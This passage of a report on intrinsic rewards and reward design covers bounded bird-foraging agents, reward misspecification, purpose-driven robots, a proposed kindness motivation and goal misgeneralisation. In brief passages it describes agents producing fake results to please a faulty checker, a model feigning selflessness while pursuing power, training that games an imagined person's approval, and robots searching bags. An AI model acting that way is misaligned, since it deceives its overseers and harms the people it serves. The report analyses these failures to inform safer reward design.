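Here $G(R)$ is the agent when it learns from $R$, and $h$ is the history of its interaction with the environment $M$. $U_E(h)$ is the extrinsic return over that history, including the time the agent spends learning. If $\mathcal{R}$ contains the extrinsic reward, $R^*$ does at least as well as that reward by definition, so the question is whether it ever does better.

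It did, by a large margin, in an experiment from *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010). A simulated bird lives in a small grid with three dead-end corridors, one of which has a worm at the end. Eating the worm gives an extrinsic reward of 1, and a new worm then appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can see the worm only when they are on the same square. It plans with a learned model of its surroundings, but the model doesn't account for anything before the current observation, so the bird can't keep track of which corridors it has just checked.

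Sorg and colleagues added an intrinsic reward of $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. The bird earns nothing for repeating an action immediately and nearly 1 for returning to one it hasn't taken in a long time. The best weights they found were 0.147 for worms and 0.989 for the intrinsic reward, so λ was about 6.7. Singh, Lewis and colleagues report results for the same agent over a shorter lifetime in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*.

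| Agent | Worms in a lifetime of 10,000 steps | Worms per 10,000 steps, over 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Worm reward only | 1.1 | 0.09 |
| Random actions | 61 | 60 |
| Best mixture | 409 | 745 |
| Agent that remembers where it has looked | not tested | 1,153 |

With the worm reward alone, the bird ate about two worms in 200,000 steps. Its model wrongly predicted food where the bird had eaten before, so the bird got stuck instead of searching. The intrinsic reward kept it moving through all the corridors.

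The bird's model is permanently wrong, so the bird needs a lasting reason to explore. Singh and colleagues point out that potential-based shaping could not have provided one, because its influence fades as the agent learns.

### Why an unlimited agent gains nothing

In another version of the task, the bird can see the worm from anywhere but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. Reaching and eating the worm can take up to eight steps. Sorg and colleagues found that the intrinsic reward helped at intermediate planning depths, sometimes as much as planning two more steps ahead would. A bird that planned zero steps ahead acted at random whatever its reward, and one that planned eight or more steps ahead did best with the worm reward alone.

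An unlimited agent can follow any policy, so if it trains on extrinsic reward, it picks the one with the highest expected extrinsic return. Training it on a different reward could at best match that return.

For a limited agent, the best training reward can reverse the designer's preferences. In Sorg's Fish-or-Bait task, eating a worm is worth 0.04 to the designer and eating a fish is worth 1, but the agent must carry a worm to the pond, uneaten, to catch a fish. The agent takes about 12,000 steps to learn this. If its lifetime is between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, it has too little time left to benefit, and the best training reward is positive for eating worms and negative for eating fish. From 26,000 steps, the best reward is negative for worms and positive for fish. If the training reward must keep the designer's order of preference, fishing becomes worthwhile only at around 40,000 steps.

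### What this justifies

These results are a good reason to judge a mixed reward by the extrinsic return it produces, but not to count intrinsic reward for its own sake. In the formula for $R^*$, intrinsic reward can affect what the agent learns, but it adds nothing to $U_E$. A reward that made the bird explore more and eat less would therefore rank lower, however much intrinsic reward the bird collected.

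The same researchers' experiments show how narrow the useful range can be. In the 2009 paper, an agent had to eat as often as possible but couldn't eat while thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best purely food-based reward penalised thirst. Performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04. Some rewards favoured not being thirsty so strongly that the agent neglected eating. In a later task, the agent had to open boxes to get food. With some rewards, it kept the boxes open more often than it did with the best reward, but didn't take the time to eat.

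*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) makes the same distinction for a pair of AI agents, one that solves problems and one that audits the solutions. It defines the overseer's objective by the behaviour that the training rewards produce, not by the rewards themselves. Bilevel methods such as LIRPG put this into practice.

One practical objection to tuning a training reward this way is the amount of computation it takes. Bratman, Singh and colleagues, in *Strong Mitigation*, call the earlier results "weak mitigation" because those results show only that better rewards exist. Finding one in the box task took a search over 54,000 reward functions, and a designer with that much computing power might do better to build a less limited agent.

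The other is that a tuned reward may suit only the agent it was tuned on. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, compared 5,196 reward functions in a version of the hunger-and-thirst task. When they changed the learning algorithm, the learning rate or the discount factor, the new ranking of the rewards bore little resemblance to the old one. They also asked 30 experts to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and 68% chose a reward overfitted to their other choices.

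This should worry the designer of a hierarchical agent, because the meta-controller's situation changes whenever the controller improves. A bonus that helps while the controller is unreliable may later distract the meta-controller from extrinsic reward. The hierarchy can also remove the limit that made the bonus useful. If the bird that sees the worm could choose the end of a corridor as a subgoal, it would need to plan only two decisions ahead, one to get there and one to eat. So the designer would have to keep checking during training that the bonus still raises extrinsic return.

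### When the extrinsic reward is wrong

The extrinsic reward is often an unreliable measure of what the designer wants, although this report has so far treated it as reliable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that designers' preferences are too complex to specify exactly, so the agent optimises an approximation. Even when the task was simple, 53% of the experts in the study by Booth and colleagues wrote a reward whose best policy departed significantly from what they intended. They tended to score each situation by how good it seemed, but the agent maximises the total of those scores over time. For example, an expert might give a hungry agent some credit for not being thirsty. If the food is far from the water, the agent may then get the highest total by staying near the water and drinking.

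Rewards learned from people can also assign value in itself to something people want only as a means. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her AI assistant can't tell whether she likes vegetables or only eats them for her health, so it may cook her more vegetables when she would rather have healthier ice cream.

The limit on the loss from the third section covers this case with a change of symbols. Let $J_T$ be the return by what people truly want, and write $J_E = J_T + D$, where $D$ is the error in the extrinsic reward. If $\pi^*_T$ maximises $J_T$ and $\pi^*_E$ maximises $J_E$, then

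$$J_T(\pi^*_T) - J_T(\pi^*_E) \;\le\; D(\pi^*_E) - D(\pi^*_T).$$

The error now has the same role that $\lambda J_I$ had before. Setting $\lambda$ to zero removes only $\lambda J_I$, which the designer added deliberately, so the accidental error remains.

Strict priority can then make matters worse. Suppose a faulty checker gives a reward of 10 for a fake result and 9 for a real one, and a bonus happens to make the agent prefer the real one. EIPO would measure a shortfall of 1 and reduce the bonus's influence until the agent produced fakes. An intrinsic reward can sometimes be closer to what people want than the extrinsic reward, as when Motif's reward alone led to more human-like play than the game score did. But Motif's reward came from a language model's judgement of good play. A novelty bonus includes no such judgement, so a designer who suspects an error in the extrinsic reward has little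 reason to expect the bonus to correct it.

### Purposes, desires and goals

*Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) starts instead with robots that have no assigned task. An open-ended learning robot sets its own goals and practises whatever it finds new or surprising, so that it will have useful skills when someone needs them. In a simple laboratory, those skills will probably match what users later ask for. In a real home there is far more to learn, and the robot may spend its time on useless skills, search someone's bag or break fragile objects.

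Their framework has three main parts:

- A **purpose** is what a designer or user wants, such as fruit sorted into different containers.
- A **desire** is the robot's internal version of a purpose. The designer can build it in, in which case it is a "need", or the robot can learn it from a user, in which case it is a "mission".
- A **goal** is what satisfies the desire in a particular place, such as bananas in this basket and pineapples in that case.

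Formally, a purpose is a set of points with non-zero utility in a space that describes what the person cares about, such as the number of apples in a basket and its distance from the table. A mission inherits its utility from the purpose. If $f$ maps the robot's observations to its desire space and $\Omega^U$ is the desire, the goal in a given place is

$$O^G = \{\, o : f(o) \in \Omega^U \,\},$$

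the set of observations there that satisfy the desire. The robot still discovers its own goals, but each goal gets its value from a desire. The robot can then reward itself for reaching a goal, as an internal critic does in h-DQN.

This divides the alignment problem into separate questions. "Purpose-desire alignment" concerns whether the robot's desire matches what the person wants, and "purpose-goal grounding" concerns whether the robot can work out what would satisfy that desire in a new place. For example, a robot might understand that the user wants sorted fruit and still mistake a tomato for an apple. "Arbitration" is about how the robot should weigh several desires against each other.

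Arbitrating between needs raises the question of priority again, because curiosity can be one of them. Baldassarre and colleagues suggest either a strict order, in which the robot attends to lesser desires only once the higher ones pass a threshold, or priorities that change with circumstances. They prefer a strict order for safety, so that a cleaning robot would put avoiding harm to people ahead of cleaning the floor.

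They illustrate the framework with an imagined robot and have not tested it on a real one. The user first asks the robot to visit people during the day. The robot also visits them while they sleep, since nothing tells it not to, so the user adds a penalty of 10 for night visits and a reward of 1 for recharging at night. A robot that does both in one night scores −9. The user learned what the first instruction left out only by seeing the behaviour, and the framework offers no way to avoid that. It does help locate the error, because here the robot followed its mission correctly and the stated purpose was incomplete.

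### Building in kindness

Baldassarre and colleagues direct curiosity towards what users want. *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines* (Hewson, 2024) instead proposes an intrinsic motivation concerned with other people. Language models commonly learn from human feedback, an extrinsic reward based on people's approval. Hewson argues that this reward mainly shapes how a model appears, and that a model with other intrinsic motivations, such as a drive to influence its surroundings, might learn to seem selfless while pursuing power.

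He defines kindness as the motivation to maximise another individual's reward. In a conversation, the model would choose its message $a_t$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R^{\text{person}}(a^{\text{person}}_{t+1} \mid s^{\text{person}}_{t+1})\big],$$

the reward the person gets from their own next message. The model can't observe that reward, so Hewson estimates it in four steps:

1. The model answers a prompt.
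2. It predicts the person's reply.
3. The training program swaps the names, so that the predicted reply appears to be the model's own.
4. The program scores the result with the model's own extrinsic and intrinsic reward functions, and trains the model on the score.

There is no experimental evidence for this yet, because the paper contains only the argument and the algorithm. Hewson acknowledges that the method assumes other people want what the model wants, which he expects to be far from true. The method also considers only the person in the conversation, so a model could be "kind" while helping that person harm someone else. Training on human feedback may make the model worse at taking another person's perspective.

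The algorithm also estimates the person's reward with the model's own extrinsic reward, so any error in that reward carries over into the kindness term. The same model generates the predicted reply, so training could raise the score by making the imagined person easier to please.

*Reward Function Design*, a post that introduces the subject to other researchers, also draws on human motivation, treating human social instincts as evidence that some reward functions produce agents that are not ruthless. It asks what principle makes such reward functions work, which is still an open question. Until someone answers it, a designer would have to test the effects of a kindness term, as with any other intrinsic reward.

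### A wrong reward or a wrongly learned goal?

All these proposals change the reward, but an agent can also learn to pursue something other than its reward. Suppose a meta-controller earns an extrinsic reward of 1 for reaching the exit of a maze, with no bonus, and the exit is always in the north-east room during training. It may learn to head for the exit or for the north-east room. If the exit later moves, a meta-controller that learned the second goal will travel efficiently to the wrong place. The reward was correct and would give this behaviour 0. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

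No choice of λ can separate the two goals in training, because they lead to the same behaviour and earn the same reward in every episode. This would be true even if the reward perfectly captured what people want. To separate the goals, the designer has to move the exit between training episodes, so that only one of them keeps earning the reward. Similarly, a reward for kindness would not guarantee a kind agent. If everyone the agent helped in training sent cheerful replies, it might learn to seek those replies instead.

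To tell the cases apart, a designer can score the unwanted behaviour by each reward separately.

| What went wrong | Typical sign | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| The bonus outweighs the task | high total reward, low extrinsic reward | a smaller λ, a constraint on extrinsic return, potential-based shaping |
| The extrinsic reward is wrong | high extrinsic reward for behaviour people don't want | correcting the reward, or learning it from better evidence |
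| The agent learned the wrong goal | skilled behaviour that earns little reward in new situations | training and testing where the possible goals lead to different behaviour |

In a hierarchical agent, the designer should check each level. If every key in training is red, a controller may learn to fetch red objects when the meta-controller asks for a key. The agent would then bring back the wrong object even though the meta-controller had the right reward and chose the right subgoal. It would help to train the controller on more varied keys rather than retrain the meta-controller.
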